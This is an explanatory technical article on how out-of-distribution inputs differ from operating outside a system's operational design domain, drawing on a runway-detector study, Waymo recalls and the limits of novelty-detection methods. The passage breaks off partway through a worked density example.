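# Out-of-distribution inputs and out-of-domain situations in learned perception

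## What do "out of distribution" and "outside the operational design domain" mean?

In machine learning, an input is *out of distribution* when it comes from a different source than the model's training data. In safety engineering, a vehicle or component is *outside its operational design domain* when current conditions fall outside the written specification of the conditions it was designed for. Engineers treat both as signs that a learned component may have become unreliable. The abbreviations OOD and ODD are easy to confuse, so it helps to spell them out.

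Deciding whether an input is out of distribution means comparing it with the training data, while deciding whether a vehicle has left its operational design domain means comparing the state of the world, including facts that no sensor records, with the written definition of that domain.

Both questions arise for systems that use a neural network to interpret camera images and guide a vehicle. The network is a mathematical function with many numerical parameters, which training has fitted to example images with known answers. It uses each new image to estimate something needed for driving, such as the position of a lane or a pedestrian, and other software uses that estimate to steer. Because no engineer wrote the rule by which the network recognises a pedestrian, the case for trusting it rests largely on the examples it was trained on and the conditions under which it passed its tests.

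### The runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one such network, a runway detector, to study monitors for vision-based landing. In this kind of landing, a system works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. The detector performs only the first step, taking one image and returning a rectangle around the runway, called a bounding box, with a confidence score.

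The network is YOLOv5-n, a small object detector fast enough for real-time use. Dario and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained copy on images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset whose training part holds 12,212 synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. They kept only the 7,868 views, about 64%, that lay within the detector's intended approach path. They trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five others. Splitting by runway mattered because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies of the validation images in the training set.

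A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is high enough. Most applications require at least 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because landing needs accurate positions. They count the network's answer for the whole image as wrong if it misses the runway or draws a box that matches no runway.

### The operational design domain

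The concept of an operational design domain comes from road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in the 2021 edition of J3016, its taxonomy of driving automation. The domain is the set of operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in Ryan and McDermid, 2024, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*). These conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. For example, the domain of a motorway feature might be divided highways in daylight without snow.

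The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2024), adapted this wording for aircraft in Issue 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under human oversight. EASA uses two terms where SAE uses one. The *operational domain* is the set of conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work as intended. The *operational design domain* applies to the machine-learning component inside that system. EASA uses the second term because engineers' descriptions of a whole aircraft system's operating conditions are too coarse for selecting and checking training data.

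The component's domain therefore refines the system's. It lists operating parameters, gives a range and a distribution for each, and records dependencies between them. For example, the minimum visibility could vary with the distance to the runway. The distribution describes how often each value should occur, which matters when assembling the training data. Whether data falls inside the domain depends on the ranges, since EASA's glossary uses *outlier* only for data outside the range of at least one parameter.

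Deriving the component's domain from the system's is a separate design task. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), treat it as allocation, in which engineers distribute the operational domain over the layers of the system and each layer gets its own design domain. They consider this step less well understood than its counterpart in conventional aircraft development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, similarly says that EASA provides high-level objectives but only limited guidance on translating system-level assumptions into requirements for the learned component.

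EASA's 2024 definitions were still current in September 2026, but they are guidance, and EASA states in the concept paper that the document is not definitive. EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments on it until 12 August. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities still listed that issue as a proposal. EASA is developing binding rules separately, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, an AVweb article, that as of 10 September EASA had yet to respond to comments on those specifications, and that a second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, would follow.

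For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues wrote down a domain of four conditions:

1. The aircraft is landing on a runway with distinctive markings, such as a centreline.
2. There is exactly one runway for which the aircraft's position falls within a "generic landing approach cone".
3. The runway is fully visible in the image.
4. It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other adverse weather.

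To be inside the cone, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees of zero, and its pitch between 8 degrees nose-down and level. Dario and colleagues based these ranges partly on the landing task and partly on the limits of the tool that generated the images.

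### The training distribution

A training set contains a finite number of examples. To reason about inputs outside it, statisticians assume the examples were drawn from a probability distribution, the *training distribution*, which describes how likely each possible input is. Nobody has a formula for the runway detector's training distribution, so the 6,410 images are the evidence for what it looks like.

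An input is out of distribution, or *novel*, if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. EASA defines the term in the same way and adds that data from another time, other conditions or another environment are likely to qualify. A single image does not show which distribution produced it, so in practice software can only score how different it looks from the training images. EASA also uses the noun *novelty* much more narrowly, for data that satisfy every parameter of the domain as written but would have fallen outside it if the writers had included a parameter they overlooked. Wildfire smoke might be an example if the domain's weather parameters covered only fog and rain. In the machine-learning sense, an input can be *novel* even if the specification has no such gap.

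Researchers commonly distinguish two ways in which inputs can depart from the training distribution. In a *covariate shift*, the same content looks different because the lighting, weather or sensor has changed. One example is a familiar runway seen from a familiar point on the approach, but through a lens that has slipped out of focus. The stricter definition in statistics is that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays fixed. The blurred runway also meets this definition, because the correct box has not moved.

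In a *semantic shift*, the content itself is new. The scene may contain an unfamiliar class of object, a known object with an unfamiliar attribute, or objects in an unusual arrangement. Large painted crosses, which mark a runway as closed, would be a semantic shift for a detector whose training images showed none. Some changes are hard to assign to either type. Snow, for example, changes how a runway looks and also hides its markings.

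### Notation, and three things that are easy to confuse

A few symbols make later comparisons shorter.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | a situation: the state of the world and of the vehicle at one moment | the aircraft's position and attitude, the runway, the weather, the light, the condition of the camera |
| *x* | the input that situation *w* produces | one camera image |
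| *D* | the operational design domain, a set of situations | every *w* that meets the four conditions |
| *P* | the training distribution, over inputs | the supposed source of the 6,410 training images |
| *f* | the trained model | the tuned YOLOv5-n network |
| *M* | the model scope: the set of inputs on which *f* gives acceptably correct output | images in which *f* boxes the runway with an overlap of at least 0.7 and draws no stray box |

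A situation is in-domain when *w* ∈ *D* and out-of-domain otherwise. The model does its job when *x* ∈ *M*.

*D* is a set that someone wrote down, *P* is a property of the collected data, and *M* is a property of one trained model. An engineer who adds light rain to the permitted weather enlarges *D* but doesn't change how well the network performs in rain. Adding rainy photographs to the training set changes *P* but doesn't affect the network until someone retrains it. Retraining changes *M*, sometimes for inputs that nobody meant to affect, and two networks trained on the same data will generally differ in scope.

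*D* is a set of situations, whereas *P* is a probability distribution over inputs. To treat the "in-distribution" inputs as a region with an edge, someone has to choose how improbable an input may be before it counts as outside, because the definition of *P* does not include a cut-off.

*M* has a definite boundary once someone has fixed a standard of correctness, but nobody can determine all of it. Dario and colleagues call the model scope purely theoretical, because knowing it in full would require both the right answer and the network's answer for every possible image. Ryan and McDermid describe a similar idea when they contrast the domain that people describe with the one a model actually has. They show a photograph of street art on a building, which a YOLOv5 network labelled as a bus. *D*, *P* and *M* are defined independently, so an input can be novel inside the domain or look ordinary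 outside it.

### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A *monitor* is a program that runs alongside the model, tests for some condition, and raises an alarm if the test is positive. A *novelty detector* tests for inputs unlike the training data, and a *domain monitor* tests for situations outside *D*. An *error monitor* tests for inputs outside *M*, where the model's output is wrong; this is known in the literature as out-of-model-scope monitoring. A *false alarm* is an alarm when the condition is absent, and a *miss* is no alarm when the condition is present.

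Many monitors compute a score *s*(*x*), higher for more suspect inputs, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a fixed *threshold* *t*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that *s*(*x*) > *t* among inputs for which the condition is absent. The miss rate is the probability that *s*(*x*) ≤ *t* among inputs for which it is present. Lowering *t* never raises the miss rate or lowers the false-alarm rate. The runway detector also has a confidence threshold, 0.695, below which it discards its own boxes. This threshold is part of the model, and changing it alters *M*.

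Suppose a novelty detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three novel images, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four ordinary ones. With a threshold of 0.6, it misses one novel image and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 lets it catch all three novel images but raises one false alarm. The *receiver operating characteristic curve* plots the share of novel images caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, *AUROC*, summarises the detector's performance in one number without requiring a choice of threshold.

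AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen input with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the novel image scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. A domain monitor that checks fixed rules, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles, gives a yes-or-no output, so it has one pair of error rates instead of a curve.

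A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful in flight. If one image in a thousand is novel, a detector that catches every novel image and has a false-alarm rate of 1% will raise about ten false alarms for every true one. The AUROC also depends on which two groups of inputs the tester compared. An AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing blurred images from sharp ones is not evidence that the monitor can distinguish out-of-domain situations from in-domain ones.

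The same holds for single alarms. Suppose the aircraft is 3.5 nautical miles out and the network draws a perfect box around the runway. A domain monitor is right to raise an alarm, because the aircraft is outside the cone. Dario and colleagues would count that alarm as false, because they score all their monitors by whether the network was wrong.

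## How can an input be novel inside the domain, or familiar outside it?

A situation can be in-domain or out-of-domain, and its input can be novel or not, which gives four combinations. In the table, an input is *familiar* if it is not novel.

| | Familiar input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain situation | A marked runway in clear daylight, 1.5 nautical miles ahead and much like those in the training images | The same approach with a hot-air balloon drifting beside the runway |
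| Out-of-domain situation | The same runway from 4.1 degrees to one side, where the limit is 4 | A snow-covered runway at night |

Two of these cells cause little confusion. Neither a novelty detector nor a domain monitor should raise an alarm on an ordinary approach, and both should on a snowy night. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The car is outside its domain, and Chinese characters would be new to a detector trained on European signs. But Chinese speed limit signs use black digits in a red ring, as in most of Europe, so one of them would look familiar to the detector even though the car would be just as far outside its domain.

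Dario and colleagues draw the familiar inputs as a region inside the domain, because engineers usually collect training data to represent a domain they have already specified. They accept that in theory neither region has to contain the other. The drawing simplifies their own data, in which more than a third of the original training images lay outside the landing cone before the team removed them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets a separate requirement for each property. The system must pass the learned component only in-domain inputs, and those inputs must also be in-distribution.

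### Novel inputs inside the domain

A domain definition names a limited number of conditions and permits everything else. A balloon in the sky breaks none of the runway detector's four conditions. A domain for city driving that covers roads, weather and speed permits a bus wrapped in a life-size photograph of cyclists, because it doesn't restrict how vehicles look.

Rare objects may have contributed to real collisions. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled an earlier version of its driving software because its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to how its software detected or responded to the barriers. A chain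 across a driveway is uncommon, so a shortage of training examples could plausibly have contributed, but Waymo did not name it as a cause.

Data collection can also miss a condition that the domain permits. Dario and colleagues trained the runway detector only on synthetic views. The test part of their dataset also contains real footage, but they left it out because they would have had to adapt the network to it. A real photograph taken inside the landing cone on a clear day meets all four conditions of the domain, but the training images included no real photographs. If an aircraft flew with this network, every image it took on a permitted approach would be novel in this sense.

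A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 may be a large-scale case of novelty inside the domain. It blacked out nearly a third of the city, including many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so dark signals were within the intended conditions. The cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. At some, they first sent confirmation requests, which arrived so close together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service.

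Gridlocked junctions with dark signals and police directing traffic were probably rare in the training data, but this is an inference, since Waymo had handled smaller outages before and has not published novelty scores for the images. Much of the novelty that day was also in the number of simultaneous requests, which no single camera image shows. The event is better evidence of extraordinary conditions inside the domain than of novelty in any particular image.

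### Familiar inputs outside the domain

Some departures from the domain change the image only slightly. At 2 nautical miles from the runway, an aircraft 4 degrees to one side is about 259 metres off the centreline, and at 4.1 degrees it is about 265.5 metres off and outside the cone. That 6.5-metre shift changes the image less than a switch to a different runway does, and the training set already contains 22 runways.

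Other limits can't be seen in a single image. Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system has a hands-free mode that works only on highways Ford has mapped and approved, and only up to 80 miles per hour, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A frame taken at 81 miles per hour looks like one taken at 79, apart from a little motion blur, and a stretch of highway looks the same whether or not Ford has mapped it.

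A change in legal limits can also move the boundary of a domain without changing the inputs. A map from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows the operational design domain for Waymo's service in Northern California, including an area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. Streets in that area became in-domain on that date, though they looked the same as before. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the department had since barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November 2026. A novelty detector fitted to freeway images before the ban would give the same image the same score afterwards, even though the freeways were now out of domain.

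An operator can also move the domain's boundary in response to the weather. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit and slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day, as an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads from its approved scope of operation. Under such a rule, a road can be outside the domain while it is still dry and looks normal.

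The events behind the freeway ban may be a real case of vehicles leaving the domain while their inputs looked familiar. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix six times failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers both sets of events and the software update that Waymo installed in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three cars still entered a construction closure on Highway 101 after the update, in one of the incidents that led to the ban, and that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November.

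A closed lane is out of bounds, but the road beyond a closure sign can look like any other freeway. Placing these events in the familiar, out-of-domain cell is an interpretation, because Waymo's July recall report on the April and May events does not mention the operational design domain or any measure of novelty. The signs and cones were also visible, unlike a date or a map boundary. Waymo gave a second possible cause for the May events, that its software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, which would be a fault in decision-making rather than perception.

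### Many situations produce the same input

Engineers define the domain as a set of situations, while novelty is a property of inputs. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes how a car's camera supplies a distribution of pixels, whereas people describe the domain in terms such as weather, road features and traffic participants. A car's sensors typically have different data distributions even when they observe the same domain.

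Let *h* be the sensor map, which turns each situation *w* into an input *x* = *h*(*w*). Random sensor noise can count as part of *w*, which already includes the condition of the camera. The map discards the date, the vehicle's legal status and, when the input is a single frame, most information about speed, so many situations produce the same input.

It can be impossible to determine distance from an image, because a camera records angles and enlarging the whole scene around the camera leaves the image unchanged. Suppose an aircraft on a 3-degree descent path is 2.7 nautical miles from a runway 45 metres wide and 2,400 metres long. Another aircraft on the same path is 3.6 nautical miles from a runway 60 metres wide and 3,200 metres long. Both runways have the same outline in the image, but the detector's domain ends at 3 nautical miles, so only the aircraft approaching the smaller runway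 is inside it. Painted markings come in standard sizes and could distinguish the two if the image is sharp enough to resolve them.

An input *x* determines whether the vehicle is in its domain only if every situation that could produce *x* lies on the same side of the boundary. Suppose that *w*₁ is in-domain, *w*₂ is out-of-domain, and *h*(*w*₁) = *h*(*w*₂) = *x*. A monitor that receives only *x* must respond the same way to both, so it will either raise a false alarm in *w*₁ or miss *w*₂. If no input can come from both an in-domain and an out-of-domain situation, some rule classifies every input correctly, although someone still has to find it.

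Almost no image passes this test if we apply it literally, because a large enough photograph of a runway held in front of the camera could produce the same pixels. In practice, it matters how likely situations inside and outside the domain are to produce the same inputs.

### The limit on any monitor that sees only the input

Let *I* be the distribution of inputs from in-domain situations, and *O* the distribution of inputs from out-of-domain situations. Their *total variation distance*, *d*, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

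Any monitor that sees only *x* divides the possible inputs into a set *A*, on which it raises an alarm, and the rest, on which it stays silent. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that an in-domain situation produces an input in *A*, or *I*(*A*). Its miss rate is the probability that an out-of-domain situation produces an input outside *A*, or 1 − *O*(*A*). Adding the two gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [*O*(*A*) − *I*(*A*)] ≥ 1 − *d*.

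The inequality holds because *d* is the largest difference over all sets. The same limit applies to a monitor that sometimes decides at random, because its error rates are averages of the error rates of monitors that never do.

If the distance *d* is 0.3, a monitor's false-alarm rate and miss rate sum to at least 0.7. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% would then miss at least 65% of out-of-domain inputs. A switched-off monitor raises no false alarms and misses every out-of-domain input, so its rates sum to 1. At this distance, even the best possible monitor is therefore only modestly better than none.

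A simple case reaches the limit. Suppose a car's domain excludes closed freeway lanes, and the only useful clue in an image is whether it shows cones. Cones appear in 20% of images from open lanes, because of work on the shoulder, and in 50% of images from closed lanes. The distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever it detects cones has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a miss rate of 0.5, which add up to 0.7, the lowest sum possible with this clue.

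The value of *d* depends on the mix of situations, so it can be high overall even when one kind of situation is impossible to detect. Suppose nine in ten out-of-domain images show snow or darkness, which never occur inside the domain, and the tenth comes from just beyond an invisible service boundary, where the streets look the same as those inside. Then *d* is 0.9, and a monitor could miss only 10% of out-of-domain images with no false alarms, but it would miss every boundary crossing. For the boundary crossings alone, *d* is 0, and the miss rate and false-alarm rate of any monitor sum to 1.

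Tests can put a lower bound on *d*, but they cannot show that it is small. If a monitor has error rates of 0.2 and 0.5, then *d* is at least 0.3, ignoring sampling error, and tests with a better monitor might show that it is higher. To show that the camera is inadequate, an engineer needs an argument about what the sensor records, such as that a permit's expiry date does not affect the light reaching the lens.

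### What can change the limit

A larger network cannot beat the limit, because the derivation covers every possible set *A*, including the one that network would use. More parameters or more training can only bring a monitor closer to 1 − *d*. A novelty detector will often fall well short of this limit because it estimates how unusual an input is relative to *P*, whereas the best monitor compares how likely the input is under *O* and under *I*.

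Another sensor can help by adding to the monitor's input. If the monitor receives a reading *y* along with *x*, the distance between the distributions of pairs (*x*, *y*) can be much larger than *d*, and it is never smaller, since a monitor can always ignore *y*. For the service boundary, a satellite position fix could raise the distance from 0 to nearly 1. BlueCruise relies on extra information of this kind. According to NTSB, it uses map data to determine where hands-free mode is available, and it leaves that mode when the driver accelerates past 80 miles per hour.

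Using a sequence of frames also changes the input, and lets the monitor estimate speed if it is given the time between frames and the size of something in view, such as the dashes between lanes. A car at 81 miles per hour travels about 4.5 centimetres farther in a tenth of a second than one at 80, which is hard to measure in an image, but the difference grows to 45 centimetres over a full second.

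A second frame helps more when it differs more from the first. If the two frames in the cone example were statistically independent, the distance would rise from 0.3 to 0.39 and the minimum sum of error rates would fall from 0.7 to 0.61. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the real gain would be smaller. A clock and a record of the expiry date would help detect an expired permit, but even an hour of ordinary road video would not.

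### Where the model gives correct output

The model scope *M* adds a third property. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out that it differs from the familiar region, because a network can answer correctly on novel inputs and make mistakes on familiar ones.

They illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of the unaltered test images. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness, 55.2% when they tripled it and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. It is unclear at which step the images became novel, but the classifier still got some right at every step. But when an object belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, no available answer is correct. A balloon in the sky doesn't cause this problem for the runway detector, which can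 still draw the right box around the runway.

The detector gave some correct outputs in all four cells. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training. Dario and colleagues ran a domain monitor that checked only the landing cone, and a novelty monitor that flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) or amount of edges. The figures below are calculated from the rates they published for each monitor alone and for both together. The examples are illustrative.

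| Cell | Example of a correct output | Share of test images | Share of the cell with correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, familiar | An accurate box around a runway 1.5 nautical miles ahead | 65% | 80% |
| In-domain, novel | An accurate box in an unusually dark image taken inside the cone | 14% | 81% |
| Out-of-domain, familiar | An accurate box from 4.1 degrees to one side | 16% | 79% |
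| Out-of-domain, novel | An accurate box in an unusually bright image taken outside the cone | 5% | 72% |

The network was wrong about one time in five even when the image was familiar and the aircraft was inside the cone. Leaving the cone or triggering the novelty detector did little on its own to change that rate. The network was right less often when both happened, but that cell contains only about 100 images, so its figure is less certain. None of the images had added fog, blur or noise, so these were all mild departures.

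## What does a novelty detector measure?

Researchers have defined "unlike the training data" in several ways, so the scores of different novelty detectors answer different questions.

| Family of scores | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Image statistics | Is the image unusually dark, colourless, uniform or blurred compared with the training images? |
| Distance in feature space | Are the values the network computes internally far from those it computed for the training images? |
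| Output confidence and energy | Is the network unsure which of its known answers to give? |
| Reconstruction error | Does a network that has learned to redraw the training images redraw this one badly? |
| Estimated density | Does a statistical model of the training data rate this image as improbable? |

### Image statistics

The novelty monitor that Dario and colleagues ran on the runway images belongs to the simplest family. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe how to calculate the same four statistics, which they chose for a drone's camera after interviewing experts on machine perception. Each statistic lies between 0 and 1:

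- *Brightness* is the mean grey level of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255. A very low or very high value suggests bad exposure.
- *Saturation* is the mean strength of colour, scaled in the same way. Haze lowers it.
- *Entropy* is −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, divided by its maximum of 8 bits. It stands in for contrast.
- *Edges* is the share of pixels that respond strongly to a Laplace filter, which picks out abrupt changes in brightness. Blur lowers it.

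Torens and colleagues calculate each statistic for every training image, fit a smooth curve to the values, and set quantile limits where the training data become too sparse to trust the network. An image could then count as novel if any of the four statistics falls outside its limits. If the limits for each statistic exclude 1% of the training images, all four together exclude at most 4%.

These statistics take little computation, and an engineer can see which one caused an alarm. However, they discard almost all the information in an image. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a runway photograph would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy. Most of the statistics can also miss a degraded image. When Torens and colleagues put transparent tape over a drone's lens for one test flight, only the edge statistic separated the blurred images from the others.

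### The Mahalanobis distance

Separate limits ignore the way statistics vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account:

*d*²(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* is the list of statistics for one image and *μ* is their average over the training images. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each statistic varies and how much each pair varies together.

Suppose a detector uses only entropy and edges, which have a correlation of 0.8 because detailed scenes tend to score high on both. If *a* and *b* are the two statistics, measured in standard deviations from their averages, the formula becomes

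*d*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36.

An image one standard deviation above the mean in entropy and one below it in edges has a squared distance of (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10. An image one standard deviation above the mean in both has a squared distance of (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.11. If the two statistics follow a joint normal distribution, 99% of training images have a squared distance below 9.21. A detector with that cutoff flags only the first image, which has many grey levels but few edges, like a blurred photograph of a busy scene. Separate limits on each statistic would probably pass both images, because one standard deviation is a common deviation for either.

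The formula does not include altitude, location or permission to operate, so these can affect the distance only by changing the image's entropy or edges.

### Distance in feature space

A neural network processes an image in layers, and the values it computes in the layer before its output are called *features*. They respond to shapes and objects as well as to brightness and colour, so they might reveal a strange object in a well-exposed photograph. For a classifier, a common detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from the image's features to the nearest class:

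*s*(*x*) = min over classes *c* of (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

where *e*(*x*) is the list of features for image *x* and *μ*_c is the average for training images of class *c*.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach is fundamentally flawed because a classifier learns whatever features help it separate its own classes, and those features may be useless for recognising anything else. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it photographs of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537,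 barely better than guessing.

The main experiment used four larger-scale classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two were vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). The foreign images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of living things).

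To estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, using the true labels, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder foreign datasets from ImageNet. They call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better. But the result does show that the features left out or scrambled much of the information needed.

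A second problem is that irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. ViT-B/16 produces 768 features. If they were independent and normally distributed, familiar images would have an average squared distance of 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A foreign image that differed by five standard deviations in a single direction would be conspicuous in that direction, but the difference would add only 25 to the squared distance, which is less than the standard deviation among familiar images.

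Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the foreign images to select 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in feature space, keeping whichever number gave the best AUROC. The Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all the gap to the linear classifier. An engineer cannot make this selection before knowing what the foreign images will be. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

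### Output confidence and energy

A classifier's last layer produces one number, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits *l*₁, …, *l*_K into probabilities, giving class *k* the probability exp(*l*_k) / Σ exp(*l*_j). The simplest confidence-based detector raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities is low.

The *energy* score is −log Σ exp(*l*_j), and a high value is suspect. Unlike softmax, it keeps information about the overall size of the logits. For example, an image with logits of 10 and 5 has the same top softmax probability as one with logits of 6 and 1, about 0.993. Their energies are about −10 and −6, so an energy detector would rate the second image as more suspect.

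Both scores depend on how the network chooses among the classes it was trained on. An ordinary photograph can get low confidence because it shows several objects, and an object from outside those classes can get high confidence. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores separated ImageNet photographs with more than one valid label from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another test, a small network was trained to distinguish cars from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence it had for real trucks.

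Larger networks also made confident mistakes. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them, with ImageNet as the familiar data and the same three datasets as the foreign data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the top-probability score missed an average of 66.5% of foreign images.

Some detectors are designed to separate ambiguity in the image from the network's lack of knowledge, for example by measuring how much several independently trained networks disagree. But networks tend to disagree less as the training set grows, even though out-of-distribution images remain just as far from the training distribution. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that a detector of this kind got worse as they added training data.

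### Reconstruction error

Another approach uses a second network, called an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image into a short code and then redraws it. Engineers train it only on familiar images, hoping it will redraw unfamiliar content badly. The score is the difference between the original image *x* and the redrawn image *x̂*, such as the sum of squared pixel differences.

The difference also shows where the unfamiliar content is in the image. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (2025) used generative models in this way to locate the anomalies in scans that had caused a liver-segmentation model to fail. A similar map for a runway camera could help an engineer tell a dirty lens from an object on the runway.

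The weakness is that a network can learn to reconstruct kinds of images it was not trained on. A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise step by step, so a detector can add noise to an image and check how well the model restores it. Li and colleagues tried this with the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It often restored images from the Textures dataset accurately, although it had never trained on them. The restoration error was a very poor novelty score on Textures but worked reasonably well on the iNaturalist dataset. Repetitive patterns may be easy to restore whether or not the model was trained on them.

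### Why density models can prefer foreign images

Estimating density seems the most direct way to detect novelty. An engineer fits a model *p*(*x*) to the training distribution and flags an input when *p*(*x*) is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that such a model can assign higher density to out-of-distribution images than to images from the training distribution.

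Glow, a generative model that can calculate the exact density of any image, was trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 and then tested on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The results are in bits per dimension, roughly the storage needed for each pixel value if the model were used to compress the image. A lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

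The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on small pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model failed in the same way. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not help. In the reverse comparison, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Compression helps explain the asymmetry. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) points out that a model may compress another dataset better than its own training data. A rule such as "neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours" works for photographs of animals, but it works even better for the smooth backgrounds behind house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the out-of-distribution data are simpler than the training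 data. In the experiments with Glow, images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

A one-dimensional example shows that the model need not be inaccurate for this to happen. Suppose the training values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its log density is

log *p*(*x*) = −½ log 2π − *x*²/2.

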